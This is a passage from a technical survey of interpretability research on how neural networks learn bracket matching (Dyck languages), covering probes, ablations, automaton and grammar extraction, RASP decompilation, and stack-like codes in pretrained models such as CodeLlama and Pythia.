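Sharma and colleagues also trained probes on the output of the final layer. In the four harder languages, linear probes accounted for 71 to 89 percent of the variation in depth. Removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on distant closing brackets.

They tested distance in the same way. Here distance means the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by nested pairs, not the number of symbols between them. The vectors had 64 dimensions, and the table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on Dyck-(20,10):

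| Dimensions removed | Those the distance probe used | Random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

At 16 and 32 dimensions, removing random subspaces did even more damage (last column), so the losses at those sizes are not good evidence that the network needs distance. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network's answers depend much more on attention to the stack top than on the directions their probes found.

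The ablations alone don't support so strong a conclusion. Even on ordinary strings, the distance probe's estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared errors were larger than those from always guessing the average. Removing the directions used by such a poor probe may leave most of the network's information about distance intact.

Another of their results casts more doubt on the method. They trained a probe that identified the type of the stack top from the same final vectors with perfect accuracy, but removing the direction it found had a much smaller effect than the attention knockout. They take this to mean that the network uses the stack top in its attention rather than in the residual stream. But the output layer receives only the final vector, so that vector must contain the type of the next closing bracket in a form the output layer uses, and the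 ablation must have left enough of this information in place. If removing a probe's direction can miss information that the network certainly uses, a small effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use depth or distance.

The head has already fetched the matching bracket by the final layer's output, so removing depth there can't disrupt the search, even if the search relied on depth.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by intervening earlier. They mapped the probe directions into the second layer's query and key spaces, removed them, and recomputed the attention weights. Attention to the stack top fell by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890 when they removed 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys was also harmful. They therefore accept that the depth and distance directions help compute the attention, although removing them after that computation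 has little effect.

They give no random comparison for this test, which is a serious gap because eight random dimensions of the final vector were enough to halve accuracy. Still, the result is what we would expect from lookup by depth, since the query has to specify a depth and each key has to supply one. Keeping *only* the probe directions also disrupted attention. That is consistent with lookup by depth too, because in Yao and colleagues' construction the score also depends on position and on whether a bracket opens or closes.

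### A test with subjects and verbs

Sharma and colleagues also trained transformers of the same design on sentences built from a template, to see whether the findings extend beyond brackets. Each sentence had a subject, up to three prepositional phrases and a final marker for the verb. The task was to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. In a sentence beginning "the key near the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key".

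Four networks, trained from different random starting points, scored between 99.2 and 99.4 percent regardless of the number of phrases. In three of them, blocking second-layer attention from the verb marker to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, which is chance. The fourth also used first-layer attention, and its accuracy collapsed only when the connection was blocked in both layers. Testing only the second layer of that network might have wrongly suggested that attention to the subject was unnecessary.

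This is good evidence that similar networks can retrieve a single word by attention, but weaker evidence that they represent hierarchy without using it. The results reported for the second claim are probe scores for the subject's number and the number of phrases, not the effects of removing either. The task also doesn't require a stack, since a network can solve it by attending to the first noun if the template always puts the subject first.

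### Removing depth from a network that counts

Singh reports a seemingly opposite result. He trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on strings of 2 to 50 symbols from Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k. After each symbol, each network had to predict the set of legal next symbols. Singh then trained linear probes for the depth of each bracket type, as Tiwari and colleagues had done.

Each probe has one row of weights for every possible depth. Singh used these rows to calculate the direction that most affects the probe's outputs, then removed that direction from the network's final vectors. This reduced the share of strings with every prediction right to nearly zero for Shuffle-2, 4, 6 and 8. Removing random directions had no visible effect. Singh shows no ablation results for Dyck-1.

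Accuracy at individual positions fell less than whole-string accuracy. One wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong, so a whole-string score near zero doesn't mean the network lost all information about depth.

The random control is also weak, because the vectors have 64 dimensions and one random direction contains on average only 1/64 of a vector's squared length. A stricter control would remove the depth direction for round brackets and check whether the network made mistakes about `)` but not about `]`. Such a result would show that the direction encodes the depth of round brackets specifically.

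Most importantly, Singh passed the edited vectors only through the output layer, which makes each prediction by comparing a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold. In Shuffle-k, a closing bracket is legal whenever at least one bracket of its type is open. A weighted sum of the final vector's entries must therefore separate depth zero from all greater depths, and a linear probe for depth is likely to find a similar direction. The experiment is good evidence that the output layer uses this direction. But that layer only needs information about whether depth is zero, and the experiment doesn't test how the transformer calculated it.

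### Why the two results about depth differ

The two experiments asked the networks different questions. For Singh's networks, the depths of the separate bracket types directly determine the answer. Sharma and colleagues probed total depth and scored the type of the closing bracket, which total depth doesn't determine. The table shows the difference with two bracket types:

| Prefix | Total depth | Round depth | Square depth | Legal closing brackets in Shuffle-2 | Legal closing bracket in Dyck-2 |
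|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 | `)` | `)` |
| `[` | 1 | 0 | 1 | `]` | `]` |
| `([` | 2 | 1 | 1 | `)` and `]` | `]` |
| `[(` | 2 | 1 | 1 | `)` and `]` | `)` |

In Dyck-2, the last two prefixes have the same depth for each bracket type but need different closing brackets. A network can use depth to find the matching opening bracket, but once it has copied that bracket's type, it no longer needs depth to choose the closing one. Both experiments removed depth near the end of the computation, when Singh's networks still needed it but those of Sharma and colleagues may not have.

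This explanation is an inference from the two set-ups, and neither paper tests it. It could be tested by scoring the Dyck networks on predicting whether a string may end, which does depend on depth. If the explanation is right, removing the depth direction from the final vectors should then hurt performance much more. Part of the contrast may also come from the scoring, because Singh's whole-string score magnifies small losses.

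### Why the attention was so consistent

The consistent attention to the stack top is surprising beside the varied maps that Wen and colleagues found in networks of nearly the same design. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found stack-top attention earlier, but only with a starting symbol. The three experiments differ in many ways:

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
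|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 1 to 4 | 2 | 20 to 40 |
| Depth limit | None | 4 | 10 to 18 |
| Training strings | 2 to 50 symbols | Under 28 symbols | 22 to 512 symbols for Dyck-(20,10) |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers per vector | 256 | 50 | 16 to 64 |
| Trained to predict | All legal next symbols | The next symbol | The next symbol |

Sharma and colleagues trained their networks on many more bracket types than Wen and colleagues did, and on much longer strings, averaging about 147 symbols for Dyck-(20,10). Over strings this long, small errors in cancelling closed pairs would add up, and attending to one bracket avoids these errors. Sharma and colleagues' networks also learned a code for each position, while those of Wen and colleagues had either no position codes or a single number that grew along the string.

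Wen and colleagues also tried slightly harder languages, with three bracket types or a maximum depth of eight. In two-layer networks, the variation between second-layer attention maps stayed between 7.0 and 9.3, against 3.3 for random maps, so these small increases in difficulty did not make the attention maps consistent across networks. But three bracket types are far fewer than twenty, and none of these experiments varied the number of types, string length and position codes one at a time. Wen and colleagues also compared 40 networks, many more than Sharma and colleagues trained, so some of the consistency in Sharma and colleagues' results may come from their smaller sample.

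### A stack or a lookup?

Sharma and colleagues call the attention pattern "stack-like", but their interventions fit a lookup better than a stack strategy. A network with a stack strategy would already have a record of the open brackets' types at the current position. If that record guided the answer, restoring the position's vector before second-layer attention should have restored the right answer, and the network should have had a fallback after the knockout, but neither was the case. The head also doesn't seem to build a full stack when it runs, since it takes nearly all its information from one bracket.

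These transformers also cannot be removing matched pairs layer by layer, as Yao and colleagues' recognizer does. That method needs another layer for each level of nesting, and they have only two layers for strings nested ten deep.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had already moved towards this view. They compare their network with a stack automaton, but also conclude that recognizing Dyck languages depends on "learning the right representations to look up the head token", meaning the matching opening bracket. Looking up this bracket is a procedure a person can follow, and is quite different from storing a separate answer for every possible stack.

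It is less certain that the networks of Sharma and colleagues look up brackets *by depth*, or that they use one rule at every depth. The tests used longer and deeper strings than the probes were trained on, but the transformers had trained on such strings, across the full range of depths. A network could have learned a separate code for each depth in its training data and have no code for depth eleven.

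Editing the depth would be a more direct test than deleting it. After `([{}`, the depth is 2 and the next closing bracket must be `]`. If a researcher changed only the depth in the second layer's query from 2 to 1, a network that looks up brackets by depth should attend to `(` and predict `)`.

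## Replacing the network with a grammar, program or simplified model

Ablations and edits test one suspected component at a time. Some researchers instead write down a network's whole procedure as an automaton, a grammar or a short program, and check whether this description predicts the network's answers on new strings.

Such a description can be scored on how well it solves the task or on how often it agrees with the network, and the two scores are easy to confuse. In Friedman and colleagues' test of deeper nesting, the transformers closed only about 75 percent of distant brackets correctly. A perfect stack would therefore agree with them on only about 75 percent of those brackets. A description that made the same mistakes as the transformers would solve the task less well but agree with them more often.

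### Questioning a network with L*

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network to answer the queries of L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown finite automaton. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

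L* keeps the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. If two prefixes have identical rows, no suffix tried so far distinguishes them, so L* treats them as the same state. This is part of the table for a network that handles one bracket type correctly, after two counterexamples:

| Prefix | Nothing added | `)` added | `))` added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
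| `(` | reject | accept | reject |
| `((` | reject | reject | accept |
| `)` | reject | reject | reject |
| `(((` | reject | reject | reject |

With only the first column, `(` and `)` have the same row. The network accepts `()`, so the first automaton also accepts `))`. The network rejects `))`, and this counterexample adds the second column. The next automaton is correct up to depth 1 but treats `((` like `)`, as a string that no continuation can balance. The counterexample `(())` adds the third column, which separates them. `(((` still has the same row as `)`, so the automaton is correct only up to depth 2 until the counterexample `((()))` corrects it.

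Membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues divided the network's hidden states into regions and treated each region as one state of a second, coarser automaton. They then explored the two automata in parallel. If one region corresponded to two different states of the L* automaton, they ran the network on strings that should distinguish those states. If the outputs did not give a counterexample, the region was too coarse and they split it. Every counterexample is a string on which the L* automaton and the network disagree, but the search can miss some, so a completed extraction does not prove that the automaton matches the network on every string.

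Weiss and colleagues tried this on a GRU and an LSTM trained on round brackets mixed with the letters a to z. The training strings nested up to 11 deep, and both networks classified all of them correctly. The first counterexamples were `))`, `(())` and `((()))`, as in the example above. The extracted automata reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM in the same time.

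Near the end of extraction from the GRU, the search found an unbalanced string that it accepted. The GRU had made no errors on almost 45,000 training strings, and random sampling had not found this mistake either.

The level-by-level growth is not evidence of a counter or a stack, because L* would produce it for any network that accepts the same strings. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, and Weiss and colleagues always gave it the shortest counterexample available. The proposed automaton also depends only on whether the network accepts each string, since the hidden states are used only to find counterexamples. A counter, a stack and a table of depths would all lead to the same automaton if they accepted the same strings, so the extraction describes the language a network has learned but not the procedure it uses.

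More bracket types make extraction much harder. An automaton that handles brackets up to depth 8 needs nine states and a rejecting state for one type, but 511 and a rejecting state for two, because it must distinguish every possible stack. Networks with irregular behaviour are also difficult. An LSTM trained on simple email addresses made no errors on its training or test strings, but it accepted the invalid address `25.net`. L* produced an automaton with 134 states that did hardly better than chance on the training strings, and the extraction then ran out of time.

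### Extracting automata from transformers

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) adapted the method to transformers. A Moore machine is a finite automaton that gives each state a label, such as the set of legal next symbols, instead of only marking it as accepting or rejecting. A transformer has no running state, so they used the vector just before the output layer instead.

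They trained three of their one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols, with one bracket type and a maximum depth of two, and tested them on strings of 100. The method extracted the correct machine from each of the three in less than a third of a second. But on the test strings, the transformers made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average. The extracted machine never makes a mistake, so it describes the task correctly but is more accurate than the transformers it was extracted from.

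In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, as many Dyck experiments do. The training data had no examples of what follows an illegal bracket, and some of the extracted machines had no rejecting state. Such a machine might mark the first symbol of `)()` as illegal and then continue as if that symbol were absent. A common scoring method counts a string as rejected once any symbol is marked illegal, so this machine could get a perfect score with the wrong set of states.

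### From a series of automata to a grammar

Each automaton in an L* series has a depth limit, but the way the series grows may suggest a rule with no limit. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) looked for the part that each automaton adds to the previous one and where that part attaches. They worked with ordinary LSTMs, whereas Sun and colleagues had extracted automata from networks with a built-in stack.

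Suppose L* proposes three automata for a network trained on two bracket types:

| Automaton | Part added | New string accepted | Rule inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A round pair at the start | `()` | A string can consist of round pairs |
| 2 | A square pair inside the round one | `([])` | Square pairs can go inside round ones |
| 3 | A round pair inside that square one | `([()])` | Round pairs can go inside square ones |

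The inferred rules translate into a context-free grammar, where R is a round pair, Q is a square pair, and I and J are what can go inside them:

`S → S S` or `R`
`R → ( )` or `( I )`, with `I → I I` or `Q`
`Q → [ ]` or `[ J ]`, with `J → J J` or `R`

This grammar generates `([([])])`, which is four levels deep, although the third automaton stops at three. Its rules can apply any number of times, so it also generates strings a hundred levels deep. For the grammar to generate all of Dyck-2, the series would also have to include a square pair at the start and each bracket type nested inside itself.

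The inference algorithm goes from three levels to unlimited depth by assuming that whatever happened once can happen again. Yellin and Weiss intended this because they wanted a grammar that went beyond the network, and they report recovering a correct grammar even when the network generalized poorly. A correct grammar is therefore weak evidence that the LSTM itself has a recursive rule.

Real series are noisy, so they ignored any part that appeared only once. They tested the method on 15 languages, training a small two-layer LSTM on 10,000 valid strings from each. It recovered ten grammars correctly and one partly. Six of the languages had the form XⁿYⁿ, and it recovered four of those. The other nine were bracket languages or variations on them:

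| Language | Automata in series | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 24 | Correct |
| Dyck-3 | 22 | Partly correct |
| Dyck-4 | 30 | Correct |
| One pair, `abcde` and `vwxyz` | 6 | Correct |
| One pair, opening with `ab` or `c` and closing with `de` or `f` | 24 | Incorrect |
| Two types that must alternate | 28 | Correct |
| Dyck-1 with extra neutral symbols | 9 | Correct |
| Dyck-2 with extra neutral symbols | 17 | Correct |
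| Dyck-1 with `d` or `abc` inserted | 13 | Incorrect |

Three of the four failures involved alternatives such as `ab` or `c` within a delimiter. L* often added one alternative first and the other in a later automaton, and the algorithm couldn't combine them into one rule. In the fourth, the automata wrongly required a `d` between every pair of delimiters, and other errors in the series of automata led to a grammar that allowed unbalanced brackets.

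For Dyck-3, some combinations of brackets appeared too rarely for the algorithm to infer their rules, and an erroneous part that appeared twice added a false rule. With k bracket types, the algorithm has to find k ways to start and k² ways to nest one pair in another, or 12 rules for Dyck-3 and 20 for Dyck-4. Chance probably played a large part, since the algorithm succeeded on Dyck-4, the harder language. Each result came from one network and one series of automata.

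The method can also express only some context-free languages. It cannot express palindromes with a marked middle, which a machine with a stack can easily recognize. Even if a network learned to recognize them with a perfect stack, the method would not find the right grammar.

### Decompiling a transformer into a program

A RASP program can describe a transformer more directly than an automaton because its operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* introduces a version of the language for this purpose and obtains programs in three stages:

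1. **Rewrite the transformer exactly.** The program has a separate variable for each route that information can take through the network. This requires replacing layer normalization with a fixed linear operation, which is harmless in some networks but not in others.
2. **Remove unnecessary parts.** Training adjusts a set of switches to turn off as many parts as possible while changing the outputs as little as possible.
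3. **Simplify what remains.** Where possible, a simple named operation, such as "attend to positions with the same symbol", replaces a matrix of learned numbers.

The first stage can produce very long programs. It turned a four-layer transformer that finds the most common symbol in a string into a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three lines.

Match accuracy is the percentage of strings on which the program and the transformer make the same predictions throughout. For bracket languages, they must agree at every position on whether each symbol is a legal continuation. The paper measures match accuracy on strings of up to 150 symbols, three times the transformers' training length, and counts at least 90 percent as success. But the pruning also used strings of up to 150 symbols, so the score does not show whether a program matches the transformer on strings longer than those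 used to build it.

The experiments covered 17 regular languages, four of them with one bracket type and limited depth:

| Maximum depth | Transformer's accuracy, 101–150 symbols | Lines in program | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 9 | 100% |
| 3 | 100.0% | none found | – |
| 4 | 98.3% | 4 | 99% |
| 12 | 97.4% | 14 | 99% |

Like the four-line program described earlier, the other two compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets and use no stack. The program for depth 12 is faithful to the network but less tidy. After a single opening bracket, one of its operations wrongly lowers the score for opening another, but a second operation outweighs it. The second operation also favours ending the string when it is long, although length has nothing to do with whether the brackets balance.

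The method failed at depth 3 in its first stage because the transformer's answers changed too much without its original layer normalization. This transformer was perfectly accurate on long strings, so the failure is poor evidence that it lacked an understandable procedure. Of the 17 transformers, one per language, 14 generalized to the longest strings. The method found programs for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three. Each of the 17 was the transformer that generalized best out of many training runs on its language, so typical ones may be harder to decompile.

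Decompiling a transformer trained on two or more bracket types would tell us more about stacks. If the transformer looked up brackets by depth, the decompiled program should contain a step that selects positions with equal depth. If it used the cancelling counters from Wen and colleagues' construction, the program should instead average over the whole string and keep a separate total for each bracket type at each depth. The bracket languages in the paper require neither method.

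### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar strings

Instead of writing a program, Friedman and colleagues simplified one part of a transformer, ran the simplified version and compared its answers with the original's. They used their two-layer Dyck-(20,10) transformers, trained from three random starting points. They left the first layer unchanged and simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

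- **Fewer dimensions.** The queries and keys had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues found the directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings, and kept only the first few.
- **Clusters.** They sorted the queries and keys from the same strings into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- **A single choice.** They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

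In a plot of the main directions of the simplified queries and keys, a vector's angle depended on depth and its length on position, much as in Yao and colleagues' construction. Another direction separated odd depths from even ones, and the clusters mostly grouped positions by depth. One could conclude from these patterns that the transformer looks up the matching bracket by depth.

With only four dimensions, the simplified transformer made nearly the same predictions as the original on structures that had occurred in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Clustering caused a similar loss of agreement. Anyone who judged the original by these simplified versions would have expected it to generalize much worse than it did.

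On new structures of up to 32 symbols, the simplified transformers tended to attend to a bracket too early in the string, and they missed the right position by an even number of symbols. These errors suggest that the simplification kept the distinction between odd and even depths but blurred the differences within each group. After `([{<>}`, for example, the depth is 2 and the right bracket to look up is `[`. But `[` is at depth 2 and `<` is at depth 4, so knowing only that the depth is even is not enough to tell them apart. A method that keeps only the largest differences between vectors may discard the small ones that can separate these depths.

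The original's mistakes on deeper strings were partly similar, since it often attended to a depth two levels too high or too low. A version with eight dimensions reproduced this pattern at depths seen in training but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

By contrast, a version that gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position matched the original closely on familiar and new structures, and did slightly better on strings nested more than ten deep. The improvement was greatest at high depths and where the original already gave the right bracket the most attention. In these cases, the original probably failed because the other brackets also got too much attention. If `(` gets 0.4 of the attention and three square brackets get 0.2 each, the average contains more information about square brackets than about round ones, but choosing only the highest score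 selects `(`.

"The second layer attends to the top of the stack" describes these transformers very well up to the depth they were trained on, but it predicts too few mistakes at greater depths. The four-dimensional version predicts too many mistakes on new structures. Testing on familiar strings would reveal neither error. Comparing each description with the correct answers instead of the network's answers would also be misleading, because the single-choice version would look like an improvement even though it describes the network less faithfully.

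Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help, but not if the network represents an important feature only weakly. They found a similar problem in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java functions. When they reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time, the simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and Java keywords. For repeated names, simplifying one head cut agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as low as 61 percent on the other languages.

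However, agreement was no worse on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training. In real code, unlike in Dyck strings, nearby text often indicates the type of a closing bracket, so a transformer can close many brackets correctly without precise information about depth.

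## Bracket matching in pretrained language models

The networks in the earlier sections were trained mostly on bracket strings. A pretrained language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text and program code. This training does not require a stack. The components that match brackets also perform other functions, which makes them harder to interpret.

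### Closing parentheses in Python

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested whether seven language models could finish a line of Python with the right number of closing parentheses. A typical prompt had a comment, `#print the string 454`, and then the unfinished line `print(str(str(454`, which needs `)))`. All seven models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so each answer was one token. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

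| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

These models have between 124 million and 7 billion parameters and are several years old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. They are still useful for studying how a model produces such answers.

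A perfect score on this task is not evidence of a stack. The task has only one bracket type, so it needs a counter at most. No parenthesis closes before the answer and every number has three digits, so a model could even work out how many parentheses are missing from the length of the prompt, without counting them.

In an earlier experiment, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, gave CodeLlama-7b 168 prompts with 2 to 12 opening parentheses, some of which had already been closed. This made counting harder, because the model had to subtract the closed parentheses from the total. It was always right when two or four closing parentheses were missing, but only 76.2 percent of the time when three were.

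This reverses the order in the table, where CodeLlama-7b did better on prompts that needed three closing parentheses than on those that needed four. The likely reason is that all the errors came from prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, and no prompt that needed four closing parentheses had more than eight opening ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that the model tracks both counts less accurately as they grow.

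### Good and bad components in one model

Both groups used the logit lens to find out where the answers come from. It takes the vector that one attention head or feed-forward neuron adds to the residual stream and converts it into a score for every token, in the same way that the model's last step converts the final vector. The scores show which tokens that component promotes.

Attention head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b scored the correct token highest among four candidates in almost every case. The whole model averaged 96 percent accuracy, so Rai and colleagues describe this head as better than the model that contains it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the head's scores were compared for only those four tokens, while the model had to choose from its entire vocabulary. The head also receives the output of thirty earlier layers, which may already have counted the brackets.

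Another head, number 24 in layer 27, favours `))` however many parentheses are missing, so it helps when two are missing and does harm otherwise. Any component with a fixed preference like this is accurate for exactly one of the four answers, so the 27 heads in CodeLlama-7b that showed this pattern may not count anything.

For this reason, Rai and colleagues call a component's mechanism sound only if it is at least 70 percent accurate for two or more answers. Seven of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 heads met this standard, and only the head in layer 30 met it for all four answers.

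Feed-forward neurons are more limited because each one adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b has a vector that favours `)))` and `))))` and disfavours `)`. The multiplier averages 1.29 when four parentheses are missing and −1.04 when one is missing. The change of sign lets the neuron favour the correct token in both cases, but whenever it favours `))))` it also favours `)))`.

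Rai and colleagues conclude that the models make errors when faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones. To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a number between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on four parentheses from 0 to about 100 percent. When they strengthened up to sixty heads, every model reached about 100 percent accuracy on every answer, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses.

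This is good evidence that the models already had the information they needed. Strengthening a general preference for long answers would have produced errors on the short ones, but the same heads worked for all four. The improvement may be smaller on real code, since the prompts used to choose the heads came from the same templates as the test prompts. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect. On HumanEval, a general test of programming, strengthening twenty heads raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6 to 17.1 percent and hardly changed the scores of CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

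In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100 percent. A researcher who found only one set might wrongly conclude that it was the model's only mechanism for parentheses.

CodeLlama-7b contains one attention head whose output varies with the number of missing parentheses and another that always favours the same answer, and the model adds their outputs together. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a pretrained model has learned a procedure or stored associations.

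### A stack code in Pythia-1B

Strings with several bracket types are a better test for a stack than strings with only one. Ji and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on strings from Dyck-(4,16). They began each prompt with the word "Brackets:" and scored the model wherever the next symbol was a closing bracket.

The model's first choice was the right closing bracket at 59.5 percent of these positions, a wrong closing bracket at 6.0 percent, an opening bracket at 31.0 percent and something else at 3.5 percent. An opening bracket was legal at 89 percent of the positions, so most of the choices counted as errors were reasonable continuations. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86.0 percent of the time.

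Pythia-1B did better than the shortcut of always closing the last opening bracket read. About 55 percent of closing brackets in these strings directly follow their partners, so the shortcut would score about 66 percent. Even if Pythia-1B closed all the adjacent pairs correctly, it must also have closed about 69 percent of the more distant pairs correctly.

The model has 144 components, of which 128 are attention heads and 16 are feed-forward networks. Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn to find the important ones, then used probes, attention patterns and further interventions to work out what they did. They assigned 26 components to five stages. (Layers are numbered from zero.)

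| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | All eight heads and the feed-forward network in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | Feed-forward networks in layers 1 to 5, and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the type of the bracket to close | Three heads in layer 7, one in layer 9 and one in layer 14 |
| Convert the type into a closing bracket | Feed-forward network in layer 11 |
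| Adjust the final prediction | Feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 |

The stages aren't strictly sequential, because one of the reading heads comes three layers after the network that converts its result. The last stage also works partly against the right answer. Removing the answer-related part of any one of its three networks raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

Ji and colleagues describe the model's record of the stack as a sum with one term for each open bracket:

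b + Σᵢ (oᵢ + eᵢ,ₜ)

Here b is constant, oᵢ indicates that slot i is occupied, and eᵢ,ₜ indicates the type t of the bracket in it. Slot 1 is the bottom of the stack. For the stack `([`, the sum is b + o₁ + e₁,round + o₂ + e₂,square. The four type vectors for each slot sum to zero, so they need only three dimensions. The occupancy vector needs one more, so six slots take 24 dimensions.

Removing these 24 dimensions from the components that update the stack cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. The model could answer with any token, so some of the loss could come from it predicting fewer closing brackets of any type. But the 24 dimensions evidently help determine the bracket's type, because removing them also reduced the model's preference for the right closing bracket over a randomly chosen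 wrong one to 37 percent of its normal strength. Removing the random subspaces left that preference at 97 percent or more.

### Is the code a stack?

A stack strategy, unlike lookup by depth, needs the types of all the open brackets at the current position. Ji and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the bracket in each of the first four slots from the residual stream in layer 5. The table gives their accuracy on new strings, where random guessing among the four types would score 25 percent:

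| Slot, from the bottom | Normal model | Stack code removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 45.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 60.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 37.1% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 20.5% | 49.0% |

This is stronger evidence for a stack-like record than anything found in the two-layer transformers that look up the stack top by attention. The record seems incomplete, though, since the probes were right about the fourth slot only half the time. The model may also store some of the information in a form that linear probes can't read.

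The ablation is less helpful for deciding between a stack and a lookup. When Ji and colleagues repeated it on longer strings, they removed the code at every position, and accuracy fell from 60.1 to 20.9 percent. Removing it everywhere also removes the depth and type information at the opening brackets, where a lookup would need it. A more informative test would remove the code only at the current position.

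Some evidence also points to lookup. The reading head in layer 14 gave the matching opening bracket about 18 percent of its attention on average. When Ji and colleagues replaced that bracket's key with the key of a bracket of another type, taken from the same position in a different string, the share fell to about 6 percent. The head therefore relies on more than position. If it was selecting for a particular type, that type must already have been available at the current position, as a stack strategy would require. But the replacement bracket could also have been at a different depth, so the head might have been selecting for depth instead.

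It is also unclear whether the model updates its record by the same rule at every depth. The four type vectors form nearly the same shape in each slot up to slot 15, but only after Ji and colleagues rotated them to match as closely as possible. If the four types are equally distinct, their vectors form a regular tetrahedron, and any two regular tetrahedra match after rotation and rescaling. The model could therefore use separate directions and rules for different slots and still pass this comparison.

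### What training adds

Pythia's developers released 154 saved versions of the model from different points in its training. A linear probe could already predict depth from the untrained version with an R² of 0.864 on strings with two bracket types, where 1 would be perfect. By contrast, the R² for the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket rose from only 0.034 before training to 0.684 by the end.

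A probe can estimate bracket depth even from an untrained model, probably because an untrained attention head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its output reflects the proportions of opening and closing brackets read so far. Finding depth in a pretrained model is therefore very weak evidence that the model learned to track it, unless the researchers also report the result for the untrained version.

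The components that mattered changed during training. For strings with two bracket types, one head in layer 7 helped after 1,000 steps, and after 3,000 steps another was the most helpful of the three studied. By the end, removing either head slightly improved the model's preference for the correct bracket, and a third head in the same layer had become more useful.

Removing components one at a time could also be misleading. After 32,000 steps, removing each of the eight heads in layer 0 separately reduced the score difference between the right and wrong closing brackets by amounts that summed to only 0.08. Removing all eight together reduced it by 2.80. Each head was apparently almost dispensable while the others remained.

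Ji and colleagues identified all of this on artificial strings, not on natural code or text. They also tried the same interventions on 177 closing brackets in natural contexts, where removing the stack code reduced accuracy from 83.6 to 58.2 percent. This suggests that the stack code matters there too, but much less than on artificial strings. They report no random control for these contexts, and other information in the text may have been enough to predict many of the brackets.

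### Writing the stack out as text

So far, the models had to give each answer directly. A model that first writes out its reasoning can use the text as memory, because it reads everything it has written before choosing the next token. For `([{}`, it could write the stack after each symbol:

`(`
`([`
`([{`
`([`

The model produces each new line by copying the previous one and adding or removing one bracket at the end. Hahn's limit on transformers does not rule this out, because it applies to answers given in a single pass. The model still has to track its position in the string and copy the stack exactly for every symbol, so even rare mistakes would introduce errors into many of the traces for long strings.

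Laber and colleagues tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. The models had to decide whether strings of up to 500 brackets, of three types, were properly nested. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length towards a floor:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the length, p₀ is the accuracy at length zero, p∞ is the floor, and ν sets how quickly accuracy falls. The floor was near 50 percent for larger models, the accuracy expected from guessing, and near zero for smaller ones, because they often gave no answer.

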